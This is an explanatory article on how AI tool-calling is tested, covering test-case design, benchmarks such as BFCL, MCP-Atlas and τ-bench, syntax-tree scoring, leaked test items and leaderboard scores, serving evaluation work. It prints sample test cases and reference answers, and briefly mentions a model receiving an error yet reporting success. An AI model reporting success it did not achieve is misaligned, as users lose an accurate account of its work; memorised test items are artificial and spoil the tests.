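# Testing whether AI assistants call tools correctly

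## What a tool call is and what a test of one contains

A tool call is a structured request in which a language model names one piece of software and gives values for its inputs. A model on its own can only produce text, but with tool calls an assistant can look up a calendar, query a database, send a message or issue a refund. A long task may take dozens of calls. *Tool calling* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the practice has several names. OpenAI launched it in June 2023 as "function calling", while Anthropic prefers "tool use".

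Tests of tool calling measure how often a model makes the right calls for a request. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which calls are right, because two quite different series of calls can serve the user equally well, and a well-formed call can still do the wrong thing.

### One call from start to finish

Take an assistant with five tools, which cover a calendar, an address book and a messaging service:

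```
list_events(date)
create_event(title, date, start, duration_min=30)
update_event(event_id, start)
search_contacts(name)
send_message(contact_id, text)
```

The words in brackets are the arguments, the input values a call supplies. Only `duration_min` has a default, so a call to `create_event` can leave it out, and the event will then last 30 minutes. The user writes, "Move my call with Dana to after lunch and tell her."

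The model learns about each tool from a schema, a machine-readable description that gives the tool's name and purpose, its arguments and their types, and which arguments a call must include. This is a schema for `update_event`, in the layout of Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*:

```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Move an existing event to a new start time on the same day.",
  "input_schema": {
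    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Identifier of the event, as returned by list_events"
      },
      "start": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "New start time on the 24-hour clock, e.g. 09:30"
      }
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "start"]
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives only the tool's schema and, later, the results, not the code behind the tool. The wording of the schema is therefore important. Here, the phrase "as returned by list_events" is the only hint that the model has to look at the calendar before it can move an event.

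The software around the model, which developers call the harness, sends it the five schemas together with the user's message and the date, Tuesday 8 December 2026. The model does not yet know the identifier of the call with Dana, so it first writes a call to `list_events` for that day. The harness runs it and adds the result to the conversation: a call with Dana at 10:00 (`ev_203`), lunch from 12:00 to 13:00 (`ev_204`) and a budget review at 15:00 (`ev_205`). Now the model can write the call that matters:

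```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_02",
  "name": "update_event",
  "input": { "event_id": "ev_203", "start": "13:00" }
}
```

The block is only text, and the event stays at 10:00 until the harness reads the block and runs the calendar software with those two values. The harness then sends back the outcome with the same `id`, so that the model can match results to calls if it has made several at once. Next, the model either replies to the user or makes another call. Here it calls `search_contacts` with the name Dana, gets back the contact `c_17`, and calls `send_message` with that identifier and a line about the new time. It then tells the user that the event is now at 13:00 and that it has let Dana know.

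OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps. The application sends the model a request with the tools, receives a call, runs it, sends back the output, and receives a reply or further calls. Each model response may contain no calls, one call or several.

Many harnesses now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. Under MCP, a separate program called a server lists its tools and their schemas on request, and runs a tool when it receives a request with the tool's name and arguments.

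Before that, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The project's blog reported 10,000 active servers by December 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and by July 2026 the protocol's software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July release removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that has to keep a shopping basket between calls now returns an identifier for it. The model must pass that identifier back as an argument each time, much as it does with `ev_203`.

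Calls can also fail. If the model had written the new time as "1pm", the calendar software might have rejected it. The Model Context Protocol page on tools recommends that the harness show the model such errors, since a model that sees the error can often correct the call and try again.

### Why a wrong call matters more than a wrong sentence

A user can doubt or ignore a wrong sentence, but a wrong tool call can change something outside the conversation. Of the assistant's five tools, `list_events` and `search_contacts` only read data, while the other three change the calendar or send messages to other people. If the model passes `ev_205` instead of `ev_203`, it moves the budget review by mistake and disrupts the plans of everyone who meant to attend. If it messages the wrong Dana, none of the tools can unsend the message. The final reply may look the same whether or not the calls were correct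 ("Done, I've moved your call and told Dana"), so the user has no reason to check.

Reading calls are safer, though not harmless, because a lookup for the wrong day can supply the identifier for a wrong write.

The usual safeguard is human review. The Model Context Protocol page advises that a person should always be able to refuse a call, and that applications should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. Confirmation is less helpful if the box shows `ev_205` and the user doesn't know which meeting that is. Reviewing calls also gets harder as their number grows. Rijo reports that AI agents accounted for 17.5% of a set of 36,289 batches of Meta advertisements, which cost money to run.

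### The decisions a test can judge

The model has to make several decisions to carry out the request about Dana, and it can get one wrong while getting the rest right.

An assistant first has to decide whether to call a tool at all. "Move my call" needs tools, but "What's a polite way to tell someone a call has moved?" does not. Models sometimes call tools unnecessarily, and even strong models can often fail to call them when needed. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that required outside information. OpenAI's o3 Pro, a leading model on mathematics and coding tests, made no tool call in 40.1% of its failed runs.

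The assistant next has to choose a tool. It could easily pick `create_event` by mistake, which would add a new call with Dana at 13:00 and leave the old one at 10:00.

The arguments have to be right in both form and content, and form is now the easier half. OpenAI's strict mode restricts the model's output to the schema during generation. Rijo reports OpenAI's own 2024 result that a model with this restriction scored 100% on following schemas, compared with less than 40% for the company's first function-calling model. But `ev_204` fits the schema as well as `ev_203` does, and using it would move lunch instead of the intended event. A model may also make up a value. In Anthropic's example, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and the model fills in New York.

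The order of some calls matters. The model must list the events before it can move one, and must find the contact before it can write to her. It can look up the calendar and the address book in either order. It should probably send the message only after the move has succeeded, since otherwise Dana may hear about a change that never happened.

A model can also mishandle the result of a call. It may read the calendar correctly and miscalculate when lunch ends, or receive an error and report success. Bandi and colleagues sorted roughly 6,900 failures by cause and attributed only 36.7% to the calls themselves. They attributed the rest to misreading the task, stopping too early, drawing a wrong answer from correct results, and similar errors. An automated diagnosis assigned these labels, so the exact split may be inaccurate. Still, a test that checked only whether the calls were well made would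 miss a large share of failures.

### The parts of a test case

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the parts of a test. A task consists of a user request *q*, a starting state *s₀*, a set of available tools *A* and an expected outcome *o\**. A model's attempt at the task produces a trajectory *τ*, the full record of messages, calls, tool results and the final reply. A scorer *E* gives the trajectory a verdict, *y = E(τ)*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

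For the request about Dana, a complete test case could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "Move my call with Dana to after lunch and tell her." |
| Starting state | Tuesday 8 December 2026. Call with Dana 10:00–10:30 (`ev_203`), lunch 12:00–13:00 (`ev_204`), budget review 15:00–16:00 (`ev_205`). One contact named Dana (`c_17`). No sent messages. |
| Tools on offer | The five tools, with their schemas |
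| Expected outcome | `ev_203` starts between 13:00 and 14:30. The other events are unchanged and there are no new ones. One message has gone to `c_17` with the new time. |
| Scorer | A program that inspects the calendar and the sent messages after the run |

The starting state is easy to overlook, but the correct call depends on it. If lunch were at 13:00, the same call to `update_event` would be a mistake. The harness therefore has to restore the same state before every run, which takes some work when the tools use outside services. For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recorded the results of outside searches once and built those fixed results into their tools.

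Deciding the expected outcome also takes judgment, because "after lunch" does not specify an exact time. The case above accepts any start that lets the half-hour call finish before the budget review, though 16:00 should arguably count too. A test author who accepted only 13:00 would fail an assistant that sensibly left the user half an hour to get back to their desk.

The reference answer is what the author records as correct. It may be a list of calls, a final state as in the table, or a set of facts that the reply has to contain. Bandi and colleagues use facts, with an average of 4.7 per task.

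Published tests are often more complicated than this. In one case from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the request is a script for a second language model, which plays Mei Davis, a customer of an online shop. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The assistant has 15 tools and a document with the shop's rules, but it can't see the script or the reference answer. The reference answer is a single change to the database, the return of the bottle with a refund to a particular credit card, and two figures that the assistant must tell her, 54.04 and 41.64.

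A test is only useful if the scorer's verdict agrees with the one a careful expert would give after reading the same trajectory. Vaghasiya and colleagues write this condition as *E(τ) = H(τ)*, where *H* is the expert's judgment. It is easy to violate this condition by accident. In the Dana case, a scorer that checked the calendar but not the sent messages would pass an assistant that never told her anything.

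### From single calls to live servers

Research on tool calls slightly predates the products. Rijo traces it to two papers: *ReAct*, from October 2022, in which models alternated reasoning with actions such as Wikipedia searches, and *Toolformer*, from February 2023, which trained a model to decide when to use a calculator or a search engine. Tests followed within months. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was the narrowest, since the answer to every question was a single API call (an API is the interface through which one program uses another). The calls came from three online libraries of machine-learning models, and the scorer compared the structure of the model's code with the reference without running it. GPT-4 scored 38.7% on one library and under 20% on the other two, often because it invented a call that did not exist. Other tests that year included requests that needed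 several calls. Li and colleagues built 73 working tools and 314 dialogues, and in some of these the model had to plan and make several calls to satisfy one request. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gathered 16,464 real APIs from an online marketplace into a dataset called ToolBench, and used ChatGPT both to help write requests for one or several tools and to judge the results.

These tests had no user who could reply to the model. Even in the dialogues of Li and colleagues, annotators had written the user's side in advance. In June 2024, Yao and colleagues added a simulated customer and a live database to their test. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of the tasks set in a shop and 35% of those set at an airline. A year later, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models excelled at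 single calls but still struggled with memory and long tasks. MCP then gave test authors a ready supply of real tools. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) started from 5,588 server configurations, discarded those that needed private access keys, and ended up with 70 servers and 527 tools. For *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi and colleagues used only 36 servers with 220 tools but wrote ten times as many tasks. The best model they tested, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2%. But in *T1-Bench* (2026), success fell sharply once a request spanned more than three or four domains. The requests have also changed. Those in *MCP-Atlas* never name a server, tool or argument, so the model has to work out what to call from the kind of thing a person would actually ask.

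## How test cases are written from user intents

A test case starts from a scenario intent, the goal a user is trying to reach. The author turns that goal into a request, a starting state, a set of tools and a reference answer, which must all be consistent with each other.

### From a goal to a finished case

The work has eight steps, though authors often have to go back to an earlier one. For the request about Dana, they look like this:

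1. The author picks an intent. Here, a user wants to have a call later in the day and wants the other person to know. The intent doesn't mention any tools.
2. The author finds the tools that the goal needs, ideally by doing the task by hand. This shows that four of the five tools are necessary, and that `update_event` needs an identifier which only `list_events` can supply.
3. The author sets the starting state, including something that a careless assistant could get wrong. The budget review at 15:00 serves this purpose. Some requests need more than one state. Coca, Gaynor and colleagues (2025), in *ASPERA*, describe a framework for generating test tasks, and the 250 office tasks that they made with it include the request "cancel the second meeting with Alice tomorrow if she declined". They test a request like this once for each branch, so Alice has declined in one calendar but not in the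 other.
4. The author decides what the user says and what they leave out. Users don't know event identifiers, so the assistant has to look these up. "After lunch" also leaves out the exact time, but the calendar narrows it down. If the user left out "after lunch" as well, no tool could fill the gap and the assistant would have to ask.
5. The author writes the request in words that a user might actually choose. "Use `update_event` to set `ev_203` to 13:00" would give away most of the answer.
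6. The author records the reference answer, and allows for more than one if the request does. For "When is Bob free next Friday?", Coca and colleagues accept either this week's Friday or the one after.
7. The author adds distractor tools, which are plausible but wrong for this request. The assistant's own tools include only one, `create_event`. Adding a `create_reminder` or an `update_contact` would make the choice harder.
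8. The author checks the case. Running the reference calls from the starting state shows that the case is solvable. The author also has to look for other answers that the request permits, such as a 16:00 start.

The main difference among test authors is that people usually start with the user's goal, while most automatic generators start with the tools and then search for a goal that would need them.

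### Cases written by people

For *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi and colleagues had experts write and verify all 1,000 tasks by hand. Each task took 4.6 hours on average, so the whole set took the equivalent of more than two years of full-time work by one person. Each request had to be impossible for a model to answer without outside data, leave no room for subjective judgment, and have an answer that would stay the same throughout the testing period. The last requirement excludes many everyday requests, such as asking for tomorrow's weather.

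In one published task, a user researching advertising wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman, and the start date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" from 2015 to 2023. The model needs three tools. One searches for papers, another finds the right database in the company's Notion workspace, and the third queries that database with the identifier the Notion search returned.

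The task also includes nine distractors. Three read other things from Notion, three deal with Slack messages, two look up internet domains and one reads a memory store. The Notion distractors are probably the hardest to rule out, since a model could easily try to read the database as a page. A model can rule out the domain tools from their names alone. Across the set, tasks offer 6 to 37 tools, with an average of 15.2, of which about four are necessary.

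An expert ran the reference calls for each task, a domain expert reviewed the task, and another reviewer looked for tool names that had slipped into the request. A language model then checked that the recorded facts were complete and matched the calls, and people audited a random sample. Even so, the user in the advertising task asks for one campaign, while three campaigns in the database tie at 15% and the reference answer lists the dates and localities of all three. A careful assistant would report the tie, but the request doesn't suggest there is one.

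Few teams could do this much work for their own tools, and they would have to repeat some of it whenever a tool changed. This is the main reason to generate cases automatically.

### Requests generated from tool descriptions

The simplest automatic method is to give a language model the descriptions of some tools and ask it to write a request that would use them. Qin and colleagues built ToolBench this way.

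A more elaborate version comes from Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, who use only the specification of a Model Context Protocol server and never run its tools. Their system has four stages:

- A language model explains each tool: what it does, what input it needs and why an employee might use it.
- The model writes scenarios, each with a request and an ordered list of expected calls, including the arguments. One prompt asks for everyday tasks and another for novel, complex ones. If some tools don't appear in any scenario, a further prompt asks for scenarios that use them.
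- The model makes up a result for every call.
- The model tries to split each scenario into several turns of conversation, in which the user reacts to the made-up results. If the split yields only one turn, the system discards it. It succeeded for just 54 of 337 scenarios.

The 337 scenarios cover seven servers and fall into 108 categories. Scenarios for Selenium, which controls a web browser, take 9.7 calls on average and as many as 17, while those for the messaging service Slack average only 1.4. Slack is the closest of the seven to the assistant in the Dana example, so this method might rarely produce a request that needs four calls. The method covers tools better, with every tool appearing at least once for six of the servers, though only 36 of 64 do for the drawing program Illustrator.

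Karumuri and colleagues had a second language model score the quality of the scenarios from 0 to 1. The average was 0.911 for the tool calls and 0.855 for the coherence of the conversation. Simple scenarios scored 0.949 on tool calls and complex ones 0.877. When a model from another company repeated the scoring, the average for tool calls barely changed, but the average for coherence was about 0.16 lower. No people rated the scenarios, so the coherence score in particular is hard to interpret.

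Although the averages are good, the arguments were fully correct in only 42% of the scored records, mostly because of wrong values. For the database Redis, for example, the generator often left out an expiry time that the scenario implied. The arguments are part of the reference answer, so a strict scorer would fail an assistant that correctly included the expiry time. In three Git scenarios, the expected calls included commands that the server didn't offer.

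Identifiers may also fail to match in dependent chains, where a later call needs a value from an earlier one, because the system makes up the result of each call independently. In the Dana case, `list_events` might return `ev_203` while the reference answer has the assistant move `ev_118`, so an assistant that read the calendar correctly would fail. Karumuri and colleagues suggest fixing this with a shared record of values, and recommend the current system only for finding broad gaps and comparing models.

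### Starting from a graph of tools

A generator can avoid some of these problems by working out how the tools connect before it writes anything. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) represents each tool as a point in a graph. In two of its three collections of tools, a link means that one tool's output has the right type to be another's input. *TaskBench* then samples a small piece of the graph, which may be a single tool, a chain, or a branching structure without loops.

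GPT-4 receives this piece and writes a request that would need exactly those tools and links, then fills in the arguments in a second step. Shen and colleagues call the method "back-instruct" because it starts with the solution and works backwards to the problem. Either a language model or a set of simple rules then checks that the finished answer still matches the sampled piece. With the assistant's five tools, the program might sample a link from `list_events` to `update_event` and another from `search_contacts` to `send_message`. GPT-4 could naturally write the request about Dana from these links.

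Three experts rated 50 samples on a scale from 1 to 5, and the links clearly helped:

| Method | Naturalness | Complexity | Match between request and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tools with their links | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 |
| Sampled tools without links | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 picks the tools itself | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 |

All three methods produced calls that matched their requests about equally well (last column), so checking only for this match would not have revealed that some requests were unnatural.

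### Why generated requests become unnatural

Coca and colleagues found that requests in several of these collections became less natural as the number of tools grew. In a ToolBench request with two tools, the user wants about 5,000 pictures "from the Random anime img API", wording a person would be unlikely to use. A TaskBench request with seven tools reads like a list of errands. The user is applying for a software job and wants to buy a smartphone, have it delivered, take interview notes, record an audio file, send a text message and install Zoom.

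Their explanation is that the tools have little to do with each other. No single goal needs both a video downloader and a weather report, so a model that has to use both will write a request with two unrelated goals. The graph in *TaskBench* doesn't help here, because the errands come from its collection of "daily life" tools, where links only show a possible order. That graph links all 1,560 ordered pairs of its 40 tools (40 × 39), so it can't rule out any combination.

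Coca and colleagues support this finding mainly with examples and don't report how often such requests occur. But the ratings by Shen and colleagues are consistent with the finding, since naturalness fell when GPT-4 no longer saw the links.

*ASPERA* restricts the tools to one coherent setting, a company with a calendar, a staff directory and meeting rooms. A language model drafts the user's request and three programs, which set up the starting state, carry out the request and check the result. A developer can run and correct these drafts. Coca and colleagues found this supervision necessary because GPT-4o's output was not reliable enough without it.

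*T1-Bench* starts from a goal, a persona and a user profile. A language model then plays the user, with instructions to mention only details the tools can handle. This keeps the cases solvable, but it also excludes requests that no tool can meet, which real users will sometimes make.

Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *FinToolSyn*, also object to what they call "artificial explicitness" in generated requests. A generator that starts from a tool for looking up share prices will write something like "Tell me the price of Apple (AAPL)", which includes the exact argument the tool needs. A real investor might instead ask, "Is my portfolio safe after the recent news about Buffett trimming his stake?"

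To get requests like this, Huang and colleagues start with 4,000 real questions from a question-and-answer platform. A language model infers what kind of person might have asked each one, which produces more than 1,000 personas. The model then combines a persona with a piece of financial news to write a new question. It designs tools that could answer the question only after writing it. When the system later builds conversations, a filter compares the simulated user's messages with real ones and removes simulated messages that are too explicit.

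This seems closer to how people talk, but a developer who already has five tools can't invent new ones to suit each question. A reference answer is also much harder to write for "Is my portfolio safe?" than for a question about a share price, because experts could reasonably disagree about which figures an assistant should look up.

### Eight cases from one intent

A developer can get a useful set of test cases from a single intent by changing one thing at a time. The table shows cases made this way from the intent behind the Dana request, varying the number of tools, the missing information, the ambiguity and whether a suitable tool exists. The starting state is the same as before unless the third column lists a change.

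| What varies | Request | Change to the starting state | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | "Is there time after lunch today to move my call with Dana?" | None | Reads the calendar, says yes, moves nothing |
| Two tools | "Move my call with Dana to 13:30." | None | Moves `ev_203` to 13:30, sends no message |
| Four tools | "Move my call with Dana to after lunch and tell her." | None | Moves `ev_203` to a free time after lunch and messages `c_17` |
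| Missing information | "Move my call with Dana." | None | Asks for the new time, changes nothing yet |
| Ambiguity that only the user can resolve | "Move my call with Dana to after lunch and tell her." | A second contact named Dana | May move the call, but asks which Dana before it sends a message |
| Ambiguity that the calendar resolves | "Move my morning call with Dana to after lunch." | A second call with Dana at 16:30 | Moves `ev_203` without asking |
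| No suitable tool | "Move my call with Dana to Thursday." | None | Explains that it can't move events to another day, changes nothing |
| No need for a tool | "How should I word a message about a moved call?" | None | Suggests some wording, makes no calls |

Several of these cases are more useful together than alone. The request to move the call and tell Dana appears twice, and only the address book differs. If an assistant passes the first version and fails the second, it probably doesn't notice the second Dana. The cases also help identify assistants that follow a crude rule, such as always asking a question before acting. Such an assistant would handle the case with two Danas well but would needlessly bother the user about the morning call.

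The assistant can't fulfill the request about Thursday because `update_event` can only move an event within the same day, and `create_event` would leave the old call in place, with no way to delete it. An author can make more unsolvable cases by removing a tool that a solvable request needs. If a developer later lets `update_event` change the date, the Thursday request becomes solvable and its reference answer becomes wrong.

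Huang and colleagues divide their own test of 843 human-verified samples in a similar way. Some samples need one tool and others need several, and the model makes the calls singly, in parallel or in series. In the rest, the model should make no call because no tool fits, a detail is missing, or it can answer without one.

The grid still doesn't reflect how often users make each kind of request. Each case counts once, but users probably ask to move a call and tell someone far more often than they ask for something impossible. Passing seven of the eight cases therefore doesn't mean that an assistant succeeds on 87.5% of real requests. To estimate that rate, a developer would have to weight the cases by how often each kind of request occurs in records of real conversations.

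The cases also vary only one thing at a time, so none combines a missing time with a second Dana. The calendar has three or four events, while a busy manager's might have forty, some of them recurring. All of the requests are short, clear and free of typos, and none refers to something the user said ten minutes earlier. Each case stops at the assistant's first question unless a simulated user answers it. More intents would help with some of this, but one author's cases will tend to share that author's habits of wording.

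### Leaked test items and fresh tasks

Even a well-written test case loses value once its answer is public. Language models learn from internet text, which may include published requests and their reference answers, so a model could pass from memory. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* that a model with web search might also find the answers during the test.

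Keeping some of the cases secret is a precaution against leakage. Bandi and colleagues published a random half of their tasks and withheld the other 500. Of the 20 models they tested, 19 did better on the public half, by as much as 9.6 percentage points. Leakage could explain the gap, but the public half may also have been easier, and Bandi and colleagues don't treat the gap as proof of leakage. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half and Anthropic's scored 4.8 points higher. This difference between companies is harder to explain by easier tasks, since all the models had the same ones, but the comparison covers only a few models from each company.

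Maekawa and colleagues generate new tasks for every test. Their program, FuncBenchGen, produces puzzles in which a model has to find the value of a target variable by calling functions in the right order. The tester chooses how many functions the solution requires, how long its longest chain of dependencies is, and how many distractors to include.

Suppose a tester asks for four required functions and a depth of two. The program first creates a chain of three functions, each of which needs the output of the one before. It then attaches the fourth as an extra source of input for one of these, without lengthening the longest chain. Next it adds two kinds of distractors. Connected distractors can take the output of a required function as input but don't lead to the target. Disconnected distractors have no link to the solution, though they may link to each other.

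Each function has a random name, such as `func_yep`, and a schema that describes it and lists its input and output types. The model receives the schemas, some starting values and the name of the target variable, but not the graph. It has to use matching types to work out which output to pass to which input. Every variable has a random three-digit value. If the model calls a function with the wrong input, it gets a random wrong number instead of an error message, so a mistake early in the chain can go unnoticed until the end.

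In these tests from September 2025, GPT-5 solved 72.5% of the tasks with five required functions, 38.2% of those with ten and 15.0% of those with twenty. Newer models would presumably do better, but testers can then require longer chains. Most of the seven models did worse with connected distractors than with disconnected ones, and GPT-5 did slightly better with disconnected distractors than with none. This suggests that ordinary test cases benefit more from a few distractors that accept the same kinds of values as the right tools than from a long list of unrelated ones.

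Fresh tasks stop a model from remembering particular answers, but because the program that generates them is public, a company can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The tasks also don't reflect any user intent. A user would have no reason to ask for the value of a random variable, and a name like `func_yep` doesn't indicate when someone would need the function. A high score would show that a model can work out which calls depend on others, but not that it would understand a phrase like "after lunch" in a user's request.

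## Scoring the choice of tool and its arguments

The simplest way to score a tool call is to compare it with the call in the reference answer. This doesn't require a working tool or a second model to judge the result, so it takes little compute and produces the same score every time. But whoever writes the reference answer has to anticipate every acceptable call.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

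The best-known test of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil and colleagues chose its scoring method because it scales easily to thousands of functions. The project's own package notes, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, list four versions, each of which added new cases to the old ones:

- Version 1 has single requests that need one or more calls. Most are in Python, with some in Java and JavaScript.
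- Version 2 added "live" cases, which came from companies and open-source contributors.
- Version 3 added conversations with several turns. In some of these a tool is missing, or the user leaves out a detail that the model needs.
- Version 4 added web search, memory and a test of sensitivity to format.

The first two versions also include "irrelevance" cases, in which the model should make no call because no tool fits.

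The single-request cases fall into four categories, which differ in how many tools the model can choose from and how many calls it must make. The examples use the five-tool assistant.

| Category | Tools on offer | Calls needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One | "Add a dentist appointment on Friday at 9:30," with only `create_event` on offer |
| Multiple | Several | One | The same request, with all five tools on offer |
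| Parallel | One or more | Several | "Add a dentist appointment on Friday at 9:30 and a haircut at 17:00." |
| Parallel-multiple | Several | Several | "What's on my calendar on Friday, and do I have a contact called Priya?" |

The names are confusing because "multiple" refers to the tools on offer, not the calls, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out. The calls in all four categories are independent of each other, so a dependent chain like the request about Dana would not fit any of them.

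When only one tool is available, the model can't pick the wrong one, so the difficulty is all in the arguments. Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces an item in which a user says that a die lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The only tool calculates binomial probabilities, and the model has to work out that *n* is 20, *k* is 5 and *p* is 0.6. BFCL scores the group this item belongs to by running the call and comparing the result, but it scores most single-request cases without running anything.

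### How syntax-tree matching works

A syntax tree records the parts of a piece of code and how they fit together, but not its layout. The parts of a tool call are the tool's name and each argument with its value. The scorer compares these parts instead of the raw text, so a call to `create_event` gets the same verdict whether the model writes the date or the title first.

The steps below follow *BFCL Practical Guide*. According to a warning on its site, the text is AI-generated, but the steps are consistent with the error messages that BFCL's scorer produces.

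1. The scorer parses the model's output into a tool name and a set of arguments. If it can't parse the output, the case fails.
2. It compares the tool name with the reference. It accepts an underscore in place of a dot, because some companies' interfaces don't allow dots in tool names.
3. It checks that every required argument is present, and that the call has no arguments that are missing from the schema.
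4. It checks the type of each value. A whole number is acceptable where the schema asks for a decimal, for example.
5. It compares each value with a list of accepted values. For text, it ignores spaces and common punctuation.
6. If the case needs several calls, the scorer first checks their number. It then looks for a match for each reference call among the model's calls, in any order. The whole case fails if one reference call has no match.

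Suppose that the user writes on Tuesday 8 December 2026, "Add a dentist appointment on Friday at 9:30." The model has to work out that Friday is 11 December. In BFCL's layout, a reference answer could look like this:

```json
{
  "create_event": {
    "title": ["Dentist appointment", "Dentist"],
    "date": ["2026-12-11"],
    "start": ["09:30"],
    "duration_min": [30, ""]
  }
}
```

The empty string means that the call may leave the argument out. Here is a call that passes every step:

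```
create_event(title="Dentist appointment", date="2026-12-11", start="09:30")
```

Small changes to this call have different effects:

| Change to the call | Scorer's verdict | Would a careful expert accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `duration_min=30` | Pass | Yes, since 30 minutes is the default anyway |
| Uses the title "Dental appointment" | Fail at step 5 | Yes |
| Adds `duration_min="30"`, as text | Fail at step 4 | Only if the calendar software converts text to numbers |
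| Adds `reminder=true` | Fail at step 3 | No, the tool has no such argument |

The first change passes only because the author put 30 on the list. If the list contained only the empty string, the scorer would reject a call that creates the same event. An author can easily avoid this mistake by copying every default from the schema.

The title is harder to match. The author could add "Dental appointment" to the list of accepted values, but another model might write "Dentist visit" or "Dr Patel (dentist)", and no list will cover every wording. Of the assistant's arguments, only event titles and message texts are this open-ended. The others are identifiers, dates, times, durations and names to look up, which usually have one or two correct values. Syntax-tree matching therefore works well for `update_event` but poorly for `send_message`. When a tool takes both kinds of argument, an author can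 use exact matching for those with few correct values and another method for the free text.

Parallel test cases can produce another kind of false failure. One BFCL request asks for the details of two lawsuits, and the reference answer has one call for each. A model that put both case numbers into a single call failed for making the wrong number of calls, although the combined lookup might have found both lawsuits.

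Matching can also be too lenient. The scorer ignores hyphens in text, so it treats "2026-1-11" and "2026-11-1" as identical, even though the dates are almost ten months apart. Writing dates with leading zeros avoids the problem.

### When only the format changes

The first step can fail a model that chose correctly but wrote the call in the wrong format. BFCL's format-sensitivity test checks for this weakness by repeating requests while changing how the prompt describes the tools and how the model has to write its calls. A model that can do the task should score about the same each time. BFCL reports the result separately and doesn't count it in the total score.

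A model's score on BFCL's cases can depend on the format in which it writes its calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, a 2026 paper, compared 14 models on 309 cases, with calls written either as JSON, the format of the examples in the first section, or as program code. The overall averages were close, at 78.6% for JSON and 77.0% for code, but the differences were larger within some categories. On parallel calls, the average fell from 85.5% with JSON to 71.4% with code. Much of that fall came from three OpenAI models that encoded line breaks incorrectly. On live cases with several tools, the average rose from 73.1% with JSON to 83.0% with code. These categories are small and their error margins overlap, so the exact differences may not hold up.

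A format can also change a score by accident. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source models, describes a program that converts schemas from JSON into shorter formats. Early versions left out or distorted some of the information, such as the alternatives for an argument that can take several types. Fixing this raised accuracy on BFCL's single-turn cases from 74.65% to 76.98%, averaged over six combinations of formats. The model had lost these points because of the missing or distorted information, not because of the formats themselves. Anyone who compares formats should therefore check that each one gives the model the same information.

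Scores also depend on how strict the parser is. *Notation Matters* (2026), another comparison of formats on BFCL, parsed the model's entire response as a call. A response that began with "Sure, I'll add that" would presumably fail, even though many harnesses could easily separate that sentence from the call.

### What the total score contains

Version 4 combines its categories into one number. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a separate testing toolkit, gives the formula:

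*Total = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × irrelevance*

The agentic score is the average of the web search and memory scores, and "non-live" means the single-request cases from version 1. Single requests therefore account for only 20% of the total. Totals from version 4 are not comparable with those from earlier versions.

The official board was last updated on 12 April 2026, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, which was still tracking that edition on 26 October. The best total was 77.5%. These are five of the models below it, with all scores in percent:

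| Rank | Model | Total | Web search | Memory | Multi-turn | Live | Non-live | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | GLM-4.6 | 72.38 | 77.50 | 55.70 | 68.00 | 80.90 | 87.56 | 84.96 |
| 5 | Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 69.57 | 82.50 | 53.98 | 58.87 | 78.46 | 88.27 | 79.43 |
| 8 | o3 | 63.05 | 50.50 | 51.83 | 62.25 | 73.21 | 81.94 | 83.98 |
| 16 | GPT-5.2 | 55.87 | 75.50 | 45.81 | 28.12 | 70.39 | 81.85 | 79.42 |
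| 23 | Qwen3-235B | 52.15 | 50.50 | 19.35 | 44.62 | 78.68 | 90.33 | 78.89 |

GLM-4.6's agentic score is 66.60, the average of 77.50 and 55.70. The five weighted parts of its total score are 26.64, 20.40, 8.09, 8.76 and 8.50, which add up to the total, apart from rounding.

Qwen3-235B has the best non-live score of the five but the lowest total, mostly because of its weak memory score. GPT-5.2 ranks 16th mainly because of its multi-turn score. Neither rank would help a developer whose assistant only handles single requests. The board's ranks also date from April, which is old for this field, and they don't cover models that came out later in the year.

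Two of the five models, o3 and Qwen3-235B, ran in "prompt" mode, where the tool descriptions are in the ordinary text and the scorer extracts the calls from the reply. The other three used their developers' built-in tool calling. When two rows used different modes, part of the difference between them may come from the mode rather than the model.

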